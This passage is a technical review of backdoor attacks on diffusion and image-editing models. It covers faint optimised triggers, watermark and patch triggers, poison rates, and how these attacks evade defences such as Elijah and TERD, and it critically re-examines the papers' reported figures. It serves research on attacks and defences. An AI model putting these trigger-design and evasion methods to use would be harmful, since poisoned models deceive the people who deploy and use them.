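On CIFAR-10, the trigger was limited to 0.2, in noise that typically varies by 1. At a 5% poison rate, the MSE between triggered outputs and the hat target was 0.0031, and FID improved from 12.80 to 11.76. On CelebA-HQ faces, with the same limit and a 30% poison rate, the MSE against the cat target was 0.0046. The paper gives no ASR, but the MSE allows a rough estimate. Chou and colleagues' clean models had an MSE of about 0.24 against the hat and 0.385 against the cat. If failed outputs were that far off, and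 both papers used the same scale, about 1% of triggered outputs failed.

The paper also varies the limit on CIFAR-10:

| Largest change to any value | MSE, hat | MSE, cat |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0023 | 0.0028 |
| 0.2 | 0.00008 | 0.00001 |
| 0.3 | 0.0011 | 0.0006 |
| 0.4 | 0.0002 | 0.000003 |

The faintest trigger is the least effective, but it still works, and increasing the strength beyond 0.2 does not consistently improve effectiveness. FID stays between 12.35 and 13.01.

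A trigger that changes each value only slightly can still be large in total. If all 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 array change by 0.1, the pattern's size ‖δ‖ is 5.5, close to the 6.21 that Han and colleagues give for a visible trigger. By the formula for the best possible test, such a pattern can be told from clean noise with an average error of 0.3%.

A second version of the trigger changes every time, to defeat defences that look for one fixed pattern. With it, the model reproduces the hat even more accurately, with an MSE of 0.00002. But the trigger's formula adds a second random array with the same spread as the noise. Taken literally, this doubles the variance, and the sum of the squared values would be about 39 standard deviations above its average for ordinary noise. A person would still see only grain, but a very simple program would detect the trigger. The large change in spread may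 also be why the model learns this trigger so well.

For inpainting, where a model fills in the missing part of a photograph, a small network makes a different pattern for each photograph, under a tighter limit of 0.04. On 64×64 photographs of everyday scenes, the MSE against the hat was 0.007, compared with about 0.45 for models without the backdoor. FID rose only slightly, from 1.00 to 1.01.

*Invisible Backdoor Attacks on Diffusion Models* reports that existing defences failed against these triggers. The Elijah defence recovered only a noisy pattern that made the CIFAR-10 model produce black images. Clipping, which disrupted BadDiffusion, raised the MSE only from 0.0031 to 0.0035 at a 5% poison rate. Clipping probably failed more because of the attack's training correction than because the trigger is faint. The correction teaches the network to include the whole trigger in its noise estimate,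 instead of about half as in BadDiffusion. The sampler then has no large remainder to magnify, so clipping has little to remove.

### UIBDiffusion

Han and colleagues presented UIBDiffusion as a highlight paper at the computer vision conference CVPR in June 2025. They accept that weakening a trigger makes it less effective, so they instead use a universal adversarial perturbation, a single faint pattern that makes an image classifier misclassify most pictures. They train a small network to produce this pattern, using a classifier to evaluate it and without involving the diffusion model they will attack. They then use VillanDiffusion's method to train that model to respond to the pattern as a trigger.

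At a 5% poison rate on CIFAR-10, Han and colleagues report an attack success rate (ASR) of 100% for their imperceptible trigger, compared with 56% for VillanDiffusion's visible one. Their trigger changes any pixel by at most 0.04, compared with 0.47 for VillanDiffusion's. Faintness alone doesn't explain the success, because an ordinary universal perturbation reached only 43.75%. Han and colleagues say the ordinary pattern shifts the noise only slightly, so it may have been weaker. They don't report its size.

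Their SSIM scores show where the advantage lies:

| Poison rate | BadDiffusion | VillanDiffusion | UIBDiffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.006 | 0.0004 | 0.47 |
| 2% | 0.015 | 0.013 | 0.96 |
| 3% | 0.011 | 0.017 | 0.99 |
| 4% | 0.37 | 0.60 | 0.99 |
| 5% | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The last row is hard to reconcile with the headline result. If 44% of VillanDiffusion's outputs failed and looked nothing like the hat, its average SSIM could hardly exceed 0.56. In an earlier version of the paper, Han and colleagues reported an SSIM of 0.69 for both visible attacks at this poison rate, which is closer to what Chou and colleagues found for BadDiffusion. The ASR figures may also come from only a few images, since 43.75% is exactly 7 in 16 and 56% is close to 9 in 16. With either set of SSIM scores, UIBDiffusion's advantage is that it needs less poisoned data, since the visible triggers do equally well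 once the poison rate reaches 20%.

In the supplement, Han and colleagues test the trade-off more directly by varying the strength of the same pattern. When they doubled it, ASR rose after fewer epochs, and a 2% poison rate was enough for an ASR of 100%, though some copies of the target were poor after 50 epochs. Greater strength therefore helps even when the pattern is optimised. But the test consists of sample images and doesn't measure detection at each strength, so it can't show how much stealth is lost as effectiveness increases.

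Han and colleagues report that the Elijah defence detected none of their models at poison rates from 5% to 90%. The pattern it reconstructed didn't activate the backdoor, and ASR stayed at 100% after Elijah's removal procedure. Removal with the wrong pattern also damaged normal images in most cases, raising FID by up to 14.9. However, in one sentence of the supplement they write that Elijah detected the trigger in a test at a 10% poison rate but couldn't reconstruct it, which conflicts with the reported detection results.

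Han and colleagues define TERD's true positive rate as the share of clean noise it correctly accepts, and its false positive rate as the share of triggered noise it correctly catches. Against UIBDiffusion, these rates are 100% and 0%, so TERD accepted all the clean noise and caught none of the triggered noise. Under the usual definitions, the same rates would describe a perfect detector. For six pairs of visible trigger and target, both rates are 100%, so TERD caught every triggered input.

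### TooBad and a rerun of UIBDiffusion

Truong and Le describe a trade-off among copying the target reliably, poisoning little data, avoiding detection and training quickly. More poisoning and longer training make a backdoor more reliable but also tend to leave more traces. Their attack, TooBad, uses a diffusion model instead of a classifier to search for the trigger.

They compared it with two earlier attacks on CIFAR-10, using a stop sign as VillanDiffusion's visible trigger and the hat as the target. The table gives ASR after 50 epochs.

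| Poison rate | VillanDiffusion | UIBDiffusion | TooBad |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 0% | 0% | 68% |
| 1% | 0% | 0% | 93% |
| 5% | 38% | 16% | 98% |
| 10% | 96% | 74% | 99% |

At a 0.5% poison rate, or about 250 of the 50,000 training images, TooBad's ASR was above 85% for the hat, 83% for a cat and 81% for a stop sign. At 5%, it reached nearly 100% within 3 to 5 epochs. The earlier attacks needed 30 to 50 epochs and twice the poison rate for similar results. With enough data and training, however, the visible trigger is almost as effective. At a 10% poison rate, its copies of the target have a slightly higher SSIM than TooBad's, 0.986 against 0.961.

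The table also contradicts the main result for UIBDiffusion, showing it doing worse than the visible trigger at both 5% and 10%. Training length doesn't explain the disagreement, because both teams report 50 epochs with the same learning rate and batch size. Truong and Le say they followed the published settings for generating the UIBDiffusion trigger. Each team tested its own attack against rivals', so neither comparison is independent.

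TooBad also worked in a latent diffusion model of CelebA-HQ faces, with an ASR of 98% at a 5% poison rate. Truong and Le treat the model as an ordinary diffusion model on a smaller array and put the trigger directly into the latent's starting noise. VillanDiffusion reached 32% at the same poison rate and 76% at 10%. In Chou and colleagues' own experiments, visible triggers had no real effect on a latent model even at a 50% poison rate. Truong and Le's results make it less likely that a compressed latent is generally a poor place for a trigger.

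Truong and Le state that defences can still detect triggers found by optimisation alone, so they limit how far each value can move and how many values can move. Without the first limit, TERD detected 77% of the backdoored models and PureDiffusion detected all of them. Without the second, TERD detected 12% and PureDiffusion 14%. With both limits, Elijah, TERD and PureDiffusion detected none.

This comparison gives no ASR for the versions with one limit removed, so it shows how much stealth the limits provide but not how much they reduce effectiveness. That reduction would be the most direct measure of the trade-off.

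The detection scores are also odd. Against TooBad, the defences have 0% accuracy and detect 0% of backdoored models. These two measures differ elsewhere in the same results, which suggests that the tests included clean models. If so, two zeros would mean that the defences flagged every clean model and no backdoored one, and reversing their verdicts would classify every model correctly. Accuracy probably has some other meaning here.

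### Why a small change can be enough

Networks respond much more strongly to some patterns than to others. Let f(z) be the image that a model produces from starting noise z. For a small pattern δ,

f(z + δ) ≈ f(z) + J·δ

where J is a matrix that records how strongly each output value responds to each input value. If J·δ points towards the target, even a clean model moves slightly in the right direction. Backdoor training then has less left to change, which is Truong and Le's explanation for TooBad's low poison rate and short training.

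A simplified calculation shows how much the choice of pattern can matter. Suppose every value in the array can move by at most a, and g_i is the sensitivity of the output, measured along the direction towards the target, to value i. If each value moves up or down at random, the effects mostly cancel and the total is typically about

a·√(Σg_i²)

If every value moves in the helpful direction, the effects add up to

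a·Σ|g_i|

When the sensitivities follow a bell curve, the second total is about 0.8·√d times the first, where d is the number of values. This ratio is 44 for a CIFAR-10 array and about 350 for a 256×256 colour picture. A faint pattern in a sensitive direction can therefore have the same effect as an arbitrary pattern dozens of times stronger. Real networks aren't this simple, since sampling runs the network many times and the approximation fails for larger changes, but the calculation shows why a well-chosen trigger can be faint.

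The sensitivity explanation fits TooBad better than UIBDiffusion, whose pattern is chosen to confuse a classifier and will help only if the classifier and the diffusion model are sensitive to similar patterns. Han and colleagues instead credit a shift in the noise similar to that of visible triggers. But their distances on CIFAR-10 imply a KL divergence of about 1.6 for the faint trigger and 19 for the visible one, which doesn't support this. A good test of the sensitivity explanation would be to train one model on the optimised pattern and another on the same pattern with its values shuffled, because shuffling preserves the pattern's size and faintness but removes any fit with the network. None of the three papers reports this test among its main results.

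### What optimisation can't change

A trigger is easier to learn when it lies along a direction to which the network is sensitive, but its total size limits how accurately any model can distinguish triggered noise from clean noise. Optimising the trigger can bring the network closer to this limit but not past it.

This limit raises doubts about two of the three sets of CIFAR-10 results. Truong and Le's stated limits cap the size of TooBad's trigger at about 3.7. A model that responds to 98% of such triggers must also produce the target image, a hat, from at least 5% of clean inputs. A user who generated 500 ordinary pictures would then see about 24 hats, so the backdoor would be easy to notice. Truong and Le check normal output with FID, which doesn't directly count such mistakes. Either the model makes these mistakes, or the trigger in the test was larger than the stated limits allow.

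The problem is worse for UIBDiffusion, whose trigger has a size of 1.80, or 3.60 if the pixel scale needs converting. Even at 3.60, an ASR of 99% would require the model to produce the target from at least 10% of clean inputs, which doesn't fit the good FID scores. One possible explanation is that Han and colleagues measured the trigger's size by comparing photographs with and without it, but added a stronger pattern to the starting noise. Truong and Le's lower ASR of 74% is easier to explain, because at a size of 3.60 a model could reach it while producing the target from only about 0.2% of clean inputs.

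The results from *Invisible Backdoor Attacks on Diffusion Models* don't have this problem, because the paper's limits allow a total size of 5.5 or more. They are the best evidence of the three that a trigger too faint to see can work reliably on small pictures, though the paper judges visibility from examples and doesn't test it with viewers.

An imperceptible trigger can have a much larger total size in a larger image. On CelebA-HQ, Han and colleagues use a trigger with a total size of 12.74 that changes no pixel by more than 0.05. This is twice the total size of the visible trigger on CIFAR-10, so a model could separate triggered from clean noise almost perfectly. In the supplement, they report an ASR of 100% on these faces at a 20% poison rate. At this resolution, the per-pixel limit is no reason to expect an imperceptible trigger to work less well than a visible one.

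### The remaining costs

The search takes extra computation, but the amount varies widely. With the method in *Invisible Backdoor Attacks on Diffusion Models*, training from scratch took about 3 days for CIFAR-10 and 12 days for CelebA-HQ on a single graphics card. Fine-tuning an existing model took much less computation, and 30 epochs at a 10% poison rate gave an MSE of 0.00003. TooBad's search took about 5 minutes, compared with roughly 2 hours for 50 epochs of backdoor training.

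TooBad also needs access to the victim model or a similar diffusion model, while UIBDiffusion needs a classifier and some images. An attacker who trains and publishes the model already has all of these. Run-time access is still the greater obstacle, since a faint trigger is as hard to insert into the initial noise as a visible one.

Some models remain difficult to attack. Han and colleagues report that on a score-based model, UIBDiffusion reached an ASR of 82% only when 98% of the samples were poisoned, and FID rose from 24 to 73. TooBad reached 98% at a 50% poison rate. All three attacks also mainly target single fixed images. Hiding the trigger may weaken the attack more when the target is a whole class, as it did for the trigger trained in the DisDet paper to evade the paper's own test.

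The stealth results depend on which defences the researchers tried. Elijah, TERD and PureDiffusion all begin by reconstructing the trigger, so a failure at that step can defeat all three. In Truong and Le's tests, the reconstructed patterns were about 40 away from TooBad's real trigger. Since that trigger's size is at most about 3.7, a blank pattern would have been much closer. The searches evidently settled on patterns more than nine times the real trigger's size, and a search restricted to small patterns might find it.

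Repeated use also makes a trigger easier to detect, because averaging the inputs reveals the pattern they share. For a trigger of size 3.7, the average of 30 input arrays would stand out by about 5 standard deviations, even to a defender who knew nothing about the pattern.

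## Triggers in images submitted for editing or cleaning

Many diffusion models take an image as well as noise, because people use them to edit, repair or clean photographs. An attacker can put a trigger in such a photograph without access to the software that generates the initial noise, but people are more likely to see it there than in the noise, which hardly anyone looks at. The owner of a photograph may well notice a white square in its corner, and can keep the backdoor from activating by cropping it out.

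The statistical tests that work on initial noise are much less powerful on submitted images, because photographs follow no fixed distribution. A pale square may be a window, and a faint texture may come from the camera, so neither proves tampering.

### How a picture reaches the network

InstructPix2Pix, which edits images according to written instructions, starts from random noise in a compressed latent space. At every denoising step, its network also receives the encoded photograph and instruction. The program adds no noise to the encoded photograph, so a faint trigger only has to survive the encoder to reach the network.

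Other editors add noise to the picture itself by running the ordinary forward process partway, then remove it by running the reverse process from there. A setting called strength controls how much noise they add. More noise lets the model change more of the picture, but also covers more of any trigger.

Purifying models work the same way, but their purpose is to protect image classifiers from adversarial inputs, which are pictures with small changes designed to cause misclassification. The added noise drowns out those changes, and denoising restores the rest of the picture. In Li and colleagues' experiments, the purifier normally ran the forward process for 75 of 1,000 steps. With the standard noise schedule, this multiplies pixel values by 0.97 and adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.25, on a pixel scale from −1 to 1.

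### Patches, text and the two together

*TrojanEdit* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2024) compared triggers in the photograph with triggers in the written instruction. The researchers backdoored four editing models, including InstructPix2Pix, at a 4% poison rate, with a fixed picture as the target. The table gives averages over the four models. False activation is the share of ordinary inputs that produced the target. Similarity compares normally edited pictures with the originals, and a lower score suggests more damage to normal editing.

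| Trigger | ASR | False activation | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch (BadDiffusion) | 72% | 2% | 83% |
| TrojDiff's trigger | 68% | 13% | 82% |
| Slight warping | 66% | 2% | 83% |
| Added reflection | 57% | 14% | 81% |
| Colour shift | 50% | 28% | 81% |
| Text, four methods | 31–92% | 5–28% | 70–75% |
| Patch and text together | 98% | 0.3% | 81% |

The patch was the most effective visual trigger, but it was only 6 points ahead of warping, which is much harder to notice. Guo and colleagues decided which outputs matched the target using a classifier that was just over 90% accurate, so this gap is weak evidence that the patch works better. The colour shift had the lowest ASR and the most false activations, probably because ordinary photographs also vary in colour.

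Three of the four text triggers succeeded about 90% of the time, but they damaged normal editing more than the visual triggers did. When Guo and colleagues trained InstructPix2Pix on both kinds at once, it learned only the text trigger, which worked 96% of the time on its own, while the patch alone never worked. They attribute this to the text's larger training gradients, which gave it more influence on each change to the network's parameters. Their proof that the text trigger must completely override the patch shows only that the patch contributes less, but the experiment supports the effect. After they rebalanced the gradients, neither trigger worked alone, but the pair worked 99% of the time. Even an easily visible patch can therefore fail because of the other trigger it is trained with.

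Patches can also reach an ASR well above 72%. In *MixBridge*, Qin, Yang and colleagues (2025) attacked diffusion bridge models, which start from the damaged photograph instead of noise. They placed patches in different parts of the photograph to activate three different backdoors. A single network trained on all the tasks had an average ASR of 61%, and its FID for enlarged photographs of faces was 161, compared with 73 for a clean model. Training a separate network for each task and then combining them raised ASR to 96% and lowered FID to 72. In a second test, on photographs with missing areas, ASR was nearly 100%.

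A user who inspects the combined model can see a sign of the backdoor, because the model relies almost entirely on one of its networks when a patch appears. Qin and colleagues hid this sign by spreading the work more evenly across the networks. The attack stayed as strong as before, with an ASR of 97%, but the quality of ordinary images fell, raising FID to 86.

### Watermarks as triggers

A watermarking program hides a short message in a picture so that another program can read it later. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Invisible Backdoor Triggers in Image Editing Model via Deep Watermarking*, used three such programs to make triggers for InstructPix2Pix. Every triggered photograph contained the same 100-bit message, and the poison rate was 10%. They suggest that people could watermark their pictures to prevent unauthorised edits, which is only practical if the watermark doesn't spoil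 the picture.

| Watermark | ASR | False activation | Typical pixel change, out of 255 | Perceptual difference (LPIPS) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StegaStamp | 95.6% | 0% | 6.5 | 0.055 |
| RoSteALS | 89.4% | 0.3% | 9.7 | 0.031 |
| VINE | 55.2% | 11.4% | 3.3 | 0.003 |

The pixel changes are calculated from the study's average signal-to-noise ratios. LPIPS uses a neural network to estimate how different two pictures look to a person, and is 0 for identical pictures. Normal editing got slightly worse with StegaStamp and RoSteALS, and more so with VINE. The score for how well an edited picture matches its description fell from 0.270 in the clean model to 0.255 with StegaStamp, 0.252 with RoSteALS and 0.217 with VINE.

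Chen and colleagues attribute the differences in success rate to how much each watermark changes the compressed latent. They encoded each photograph with and without its watermark and measured the distance between the two results. StegaStamp had both the largest distance and the highest success rate. This makes sense because the editing network receives only the encoded photograph. Pixel change predicts success less well, since RoSteALS altered the pixels more than StegaStamp but worked less often.

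The LPIPS scores suggest a trade-off between stealth and effectiveness, because the easier each of the three watermarks should be to see, the higher its ASR was. But three watermarks are too few to establish a rule, and Chen and colleagues judged visibility from sample pictures without testing viewers. Even StegaStamp's photographs look much like the originals in those samples, so a trigger can apparently be very effective without being obvious.

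ASR also depended heavily on the training objective. With only the usual noise-prediction loss, it was 62% for StegaStamp and 34% for RoSteALS. The higher figures in the table required a second loss that compares the decoded output with the desired picture pixel by pixel. In Guo and colleagues' tests, the patch worked on the same editor 75% of the time, with less than half the poison rate and 3,000 training steps, compared with roughly 20,000 for StegaStamp. It is therefore unclear whether a patch or a watermark would work better under equal conditions.

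### Hidden pictures and artistic styles

*Parasite* presents an attack that hides one picture inside another and uses the hidden picture as both trigger and target. The model learns to reveal whatever picture is hidden, so the attacker can choose a new target after training. In two models based on Stable Diffusion, ASR ranged from 97.6% to 99.7%, and was still about 98% for hidden pictures that weren't in the training data. The quality of normal images hardly changed; in one case, FID was 50.1, compared with a baseline of 51.2.

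*Parasite* also tests the trade-off by varying the strength of the hidden picture. In the sample images, its outline is easy to see at a strength of 0.25 and almost impossible to see below 0.1. ASR and normal image quality both declined somewhat as the trigger became fainter, and image quality deteriorated badly at 0.01. The paper recommends 0.05 as the best balance. There is therefore a range of strengths in which the trigger is both effective and hard to see.

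The attack's success also depends on how much noise the editor adds. The target was clear at an editing strength of 0.2, began to blend into the background at 0.4 and 0.6, and disappeared above 0.8. The ASR of about 98% therefore applies to fairly light edits.

Gungnir instead uses a trigger that is visible but unsuspicious. With the style of Van Gogh's *The Starry Night* as the trigger, Zhang and colleagues reported an ASR of 61.5% at a 5% poison rate, well below the 90% and 99.5% they list for TrojDiff and VillanDiffusion. They attribute this partly to the models, which often fail to reproduce the style well enough to activate the backdoor. ASR rose significantly when they added a module that enforces the style.

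At the noisiest steps, a picture in any style is almost pure noise, so a network trained to respond there can respond to the noise instead of the trigger and produce the target for every input. Zhang and colleagues avoided this by training the backdoor only at the less noisy steps. Including more steps raised ASR but made normal images worse.

An ordinary user can also activate the backdoor by asking for a picture in the chosen style. A popular style could therefore expose the attack, whereas few people would submit a particular watermark by chance.

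Both papers report that Elijah and TERD detected none of their backdoors, but this is weak evidence of how visible the triggers are. Both defences use trigger inversion to look for a fixed pattern in the initial noise, whereas these triggers are in the submitted picture, so even an obvious patch in the photograph might escape them. Gungnir's backdoor also survived limited fine-tuning on pictures in five styles, including the trigger style.

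### Why noise defeats some triggers

Li and colleagues' work on purifying models shows more clearly how noise affects different triggers. They counted an attack as successful if, after purification, the classifier either misclassified the picture or put it in a class the attacker had chosen. The table gives their CIFAR-10 results with the original sampler. Where it lists two accuracies, the first is for the attack that aims for any wrong class. With a clean purifier, the classifier classified 89.2% of ordinary pictures correctly.

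| Trigger | ASR, any wrong class | ASR, chosen class | Accuracy on ordinary pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faint optimised pattern over the whole picture | 81.7% | 78.4% | 89.0% |
| 5×5 patch | 87.3% | 73.8% | 80.6% |
| Warping | 64.3% | 36.7% | 81.3% / 78.4% |
| Blended picture | 47.2% | 20.1% | 81.6% / 77.6% |
| Different pattern for each picture | 59.2% | 26.3% | 47.6% / 26.1% |

The patch, warping and blended picture are the fairest triggers to compare, because none was optimised to fool the classifier. The patch worked much better than the other two, which made training unstable and often caused it to collapse. Li and colleagues suggest that noise hides blended and warped patterns more easily, so clean and triggered inputs become mixed together inside the model.

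A trigger blended into a picture becomes harder to detect as noise is added. Suppose a pattern whose values are all −1 or 1 is blended over a whole CIFAR-10 picture at 6% opacity, which gives it a Euclidean norm of about 3.3. After 75 noising steps, the norm of what remains of the pattern is about 13 times the standard deviation of the noise, so the best possible test would almost never miss it. After 500 steps the ratio is about 1, and the test would be wrong about 31% of the time even with access to the original picture.

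Purification therefore adds too little noise to hide a pattern of this size. The published training procedure for the patch, warped and blended triggers, however, uses steps from the whole range. At the noisier steps, the network receives almost identical arrays but has to restore some and corrupt others. Zhang and colleagues had a similar problem with styles. Li and colleagues also found training more effective when they used triggered pictures only at the less noisy steps.

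Their faint optimised pattern shows that a subtle trigger can overcome this difficulty. It outperformed the patch when the attacker chose the class, and it hardly affected accuracy on ordinary pictures. The gap was much wider with three other samplers, where the pattern reached 77% to 79% and the patch 40% to 44%. ASR stayed near 78% as the noise added during purification increased from 25 to 125 steps.

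The pattern has an advantage over a patch partly because it already contains changes that mislead the classifier. The purifier only has to preserve these changes, whereas with a patch it has to create them. The pattern's size also matters, since ASR fell from about 80% to about 10% when Li and colleagues reduced it from the full 32×32 pixels to 16×16.

A visible trigger can also be harder to detect from the model. Li and colleagues tested purifiers by adding noise to ordinary pictures until almost nothing of them remained, then having the purifier generate new ones. A backdoored purifier tends to add the optimised pattern to the new pictures, which makes the classifier's predictions less varied. This effect was clearest when the attacker had chosen a target class. But Li and colleagues say the test won't reveal a backdoor with a patch trigger, because the patch doesn't cause misclassification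 on its own.

Users can also train the classifier to resist adversarial inputs, which cut the chosen-class ASR to about 10%. Li and colleagues raised it to between 20% and 37% by optimising the pattern against a similarly trained classifier and making it stronger (for example, 20% of the picture instead of 6%), but the stronger pattern made the trigger easier to see.

### A different trigger for each picture

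An attacker can try to defeat trigger inversion by giving every picture its own trigger. This worked badly in Li and colleagues' experiments. The attack success rate was 59.2%, but the classifier already got 52.4% of ordinary pictures wrong. Training often collapsed, and purified pictures contained a lot of leftover noise. Li and colleagues suspect that the individual triggers were too similar to random noise.

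*GoodDiffusion* avoided this problem in diffusion bridge models. It uses a backdoor to protect a model from theft, so the model repairs a photograph only if it contains a valid signature, and otherwise returns a warning image. A second network, trained together with the model, makes a different signature for each photograph. The model wrongly rejected at most 0.25% of signed face photographs when enlarging or sharpening them. *Invisible Backdoor Attacks on Diffusion Models* also uses a network to make a different trigger for each image in inpainting, although Chen and colleagues say people can still see these triggers.

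Joint training may explain the better results. Li and colleagues calculated each pattern separately, which may have left the purifier with no common feature to recognise. A signature network can learn to include such a feature in all its patterns. A bridge model also starts from the submitted picture with no added noise.

*GoodDiffusion* also compares individual signatures with a fixed one, a small patch of noise in the corner. The test simulates a thief who has the model and some photographs but no valid signature, and searches for one pattern that unlocks every repair. With the fixed signature, the recovered pattern worked for 69% of photographs with missing areas and for almost all blurred or low-resolution ones. With individual signatures, the search almost never succeeded. Using individual signatures had no consistent effect on the quality of authorised repairs. Their FID was 28 for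 enlargement, 19 for missing areas and 30 for blur, compared with 26, 23 and 25 for the fixed signature. The test doesn't include a thief who trains a network to produce signatures, which would be a more suitable attack.

### Compression, resizing and cropping

Websites and messaging services often compress and resize photographs, and users crop them. *Backdoor Attacks under Lossy Compression* (2026), a general study of backdoors, reports that invisible triggers tend to rely on fine detail, which compression suppresses or distorts. Stronger compression made these backdoors harder to implant.

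The watermark triggers held up better under compression. Chen and colleagues altered watermarked photographs before giving them to the backdoored editor:

| Change to the photograph | ASR, StegaStamp | ASR, RoSteALS |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96% | 89% |
| Erasing part of it | 93% | 91% |
| JPEG compression | 85% | 87% |
| Added noise | 82% | 62% |
| Brightness | 78% | 76% |
| Contrast | 68% | 76% |
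| Blur | 20% | 19% |
| Cropping and resizing | 20% | 3% |
| Rotation | 2% | 1% |

JPEG compression also caused StegaStamp's backdoor to activate on 8% of photographs without a watermark. Cropping and rotation move the watermark within the picture, so the editing model may have learned to respond to it only in a fixed position. A user who doesn't know about the trigger can therefore disable it by cropping the photograph.

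There is less evidence about the other triggers. Guo and colleagues' combination of patch and text still had an ASR above 85% when they reduced image quality to 60%, but they didn't test resizing or cropping. *Parasite* suggests that its hidden pictures can usually survive moderate compression, but doesn't test the attack on compressed images. An artistic style would probably survive cropping because it covers the whole picture, but Zhang and colleagues didn't test this either.

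Explicit patches in submitted photographs are clearly less stealthy, because people can see them and crop them out. The evidence that they are also more effective is much weaker, since a watermark, a hidden picture and a faint optimised pattern all achieved high success rates. Hidden triggers may be more fragile when people process the photographs, but testing this would require applying the same crops, rotations and blurring to both patches and watermarks.

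## Whether the published comparisons are fair

A fair comparison of trigger locations would keep the model, training data, target, poison rate and number of training steps the same and change only where the trigger goes. No published experiment on diffusion models appears to do this. The existing studies change several things at once, so they can show that a particular attack works but can't support a general ranking of image-level and latent-space triggers.

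### The nearest comparisons of location

Among diffusion studies, VillanDiffusion comes closest to a fair comparison, because Chou and colleagues used the same pictures as triggers in a pixel model and a latent model. But the networks and training settings differed, and when Truong and Le ran the same attack on a latent model, it needed far less poisoned data than in Chou and colleagues' test. Because the two results differ so much, neither reliably measures how much moving the trigger to latent space weakens the attack.

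Two studies of classifiers reached opposite results. *Is It Possible to Backdoor Face Forgery Detection with Natural Triggers?* (2024) attacks programs that detect fake faces. Its latent-space trigger was slightly less successful than most of the five pixel-space attacks it was compared with, and the paper suggests that semantic features are harder for a classifier to associate with a target than a patch is. The gap could shrink as the poison rate rose. InvLBA's latent trigger outperformed all six pixel-level attacks it was compared with. Both studies used a new trigger designed for the latent space instead of moving an existing one there, so their results can't separate the effect of a trigger's location from the effect of its design.

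Visibility usually changes along with location too. Suppose a visible pattern in the pixels has an ASR 20 percentage points higher than a faint change in a latent. Visibility might explain all 20 points. It might also be worth 30 points, with the latent location giving back 10. To separate the two effects, a researcher needs a visible and a faint trigger in each place. The average effect of moving to the latent is then

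½·[(V_latent − V_pixel) + (F_latent − F_pixel)]

where V and F are the ASRs of the visible and faint triggers.

The researcher also has to decide what counts as the same trigger in an image and in a latent, since a latent has fewer values and they are on a different scale. One reasonable choice is to match the trigger's total size relative to the noise, because that determines how well the best possible test could detect it.

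### Other differences between the triggers

Studies of faint triggers, including TooBad and UIBDiffusion, often compare an optimised pattern with a picture that has not been optimised. Truong and Le observed that the choice of visible trigger matters, and that a pair of glasses might work much better than a stop sign under identical training. Faint triggers also vary in effectiveness. In Han and colleagues' tests, ASR differed more between two faint triggers than between the better of them and VillanDiffusion's visible trigger. A fairer comparison would be between an optimised faint trigger and a visible trigger found by the same kind of search.

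VillanDiffusion pastes its trigger over part of each poisoned picture, while TooBad and UIBDiffusion spread theirs over the whole picture. This difference could account for some of the advantage. For several detection results, Han and colleagues also copied the numbers for visible triggers from the papers that introduced Elijah and TERD, so the visible and faint triggers didn't go through the same test.

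A difference in effectiveness can disappear when the poison rate is high enough, as TooBad's lead over the visible stop sign almost did at 10%. Once both triggers are close to 100% ASR, it is hard to tell from that number which is easier to learn. The poison rate or number of epochs each needs to reach 90% would be more informative.

A perfect score is also weak evidence if it comes from only a few images. If 16 out of 16 triggered images match the target, the true success rate could be as low as 83%, at the 95% confidence level. With 1,000 out of 1,000, the lower limit rises to 99.7%.

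Even the poison rate doesn't always mean the same thing. *How to Backdoor Consistency Models?* (2024), which attacks a faster relative of diffusion models, defines it as the fraction of training time spent on the backdoor.

The poison rate also affects how stealthy a backdoor appears. When Truong and Le raised it from 10% to 50% for a small stop sign, Elijah, TERD and PureDiffusion generally became better at recovering the trigger. One trigger can therefore look stealthier than another because the researchers used less poisoned data. *Low-ASR Backdoors* (Riaz and Yu, 2026) showed with image classifiers that an attacker can make a backdoor stealthier without changing the trigger by deliberately lowering its ASR, which weakens the signals that defences rely on. Detection rates are easiest to compare between backdoors with similar ASRs.

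The choice of target can hide how much effectiveness a trigger loses by being stealthy. Aiken and colleagues point out that earlier work almost always uses a single fixed output image. A fixed image is an easier target than a class because the network has to learn only one picture. If Sui and colleagues had tested only a fixed image, for example, they would have missed that their histogram-evading trigger had a lower attack success rate when the target was horses.

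### How often the backdoor activates by mistake

ASR counts only triggered inputs, so a model that always produced the target, with or without the trigger, would score 100%. To rule this out, researchers need the false-activation rate. Some image-editing studies, including TrojanEdit, report it, but studies of triggers in the initial noise rarely do.

Aiken and colleagues are an exception because they measure backdoor outputs separately for clean and triggered noise, and for the victim class and other classes. These separate measurements are essential because their attack needs no inserted trigger.

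Most other studies rely on FID to show that normal generation still works. Truong and Le do too, although they recognise that a damaged model may occasionally produce the target without the trigger. FID can miss a small number of these unwanted targets if the images also change in other ways. In Chou and colleagues' BadDiffusion experiments, for example, fine-tuning roughly halved the FID, and an improvement that large could easily hide a few copies of the target.

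False activations are easy to count when the target is one fixed image. The researcher generates images from clean noise and applies the matching rule used for ASR. If none of 10,000 images matches, the true rate is probably below 0.03%. The count matters most for faint triggers, because a model can most easily confuse them with ordinary noise.

### What the BackdoorDM benchmark found

A shared protocol removes some of these differences. In BackdoorDM, Lin and colleagues ran four attacks with triggers in the initial noise on the same CIFAR-10 model, with a cartoon cat as the target and a nominal poison rate of 10%. InviBackdoor is their name for the attack from *Invisible Backdoor Attacks on Diffusion Models*. The last column gives the MSE after they applied Elijah to remove the backdoor, so a large increase means the defence worked.

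| Attack | Trigger | MSE | FID | Running time | MSE after Elijah |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadDiffusion | Grey box | 0.020 | 18.2 | 1.1 hours | 0.36 |
| VillanDiffusion | Grey box | 0.030 | 13.5 | 1.1 hours | 0.16 |
| TrojDiff | Blended Hello Kitty | 0.070 | 19.7 | 23 hours | 0.11 |
| InviBackdoor | Faint, learned | 0.095 | 58.2 | 9 hours | 0.095 |

At face value, these results support the usual trade-off between effectiveness and stealth. The faint trigger reproduced the target least accurately, and the model backdoored with it produced the worst normal images, but it was the only trigger that Elijah didn't weaken at all.

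The trigger's faintness probably didn't cause the poor scores. InviBackdoor's designers used the same limit on each value, with a cat as the target, and reported almost perfect copies and much better normal images. In the benchmark, Elijah's retraining also lowered the FID by 39 points, to about 19, while the backdoor worked as well as before. If the faint trigger had ruined the normal images, it should have been difficult to repair them without disturbing the backdoor. A problem in the original training run seems more likely. Lin and colleagues list only one random seed, so the results don't show whether a second run would have produced similar scores.

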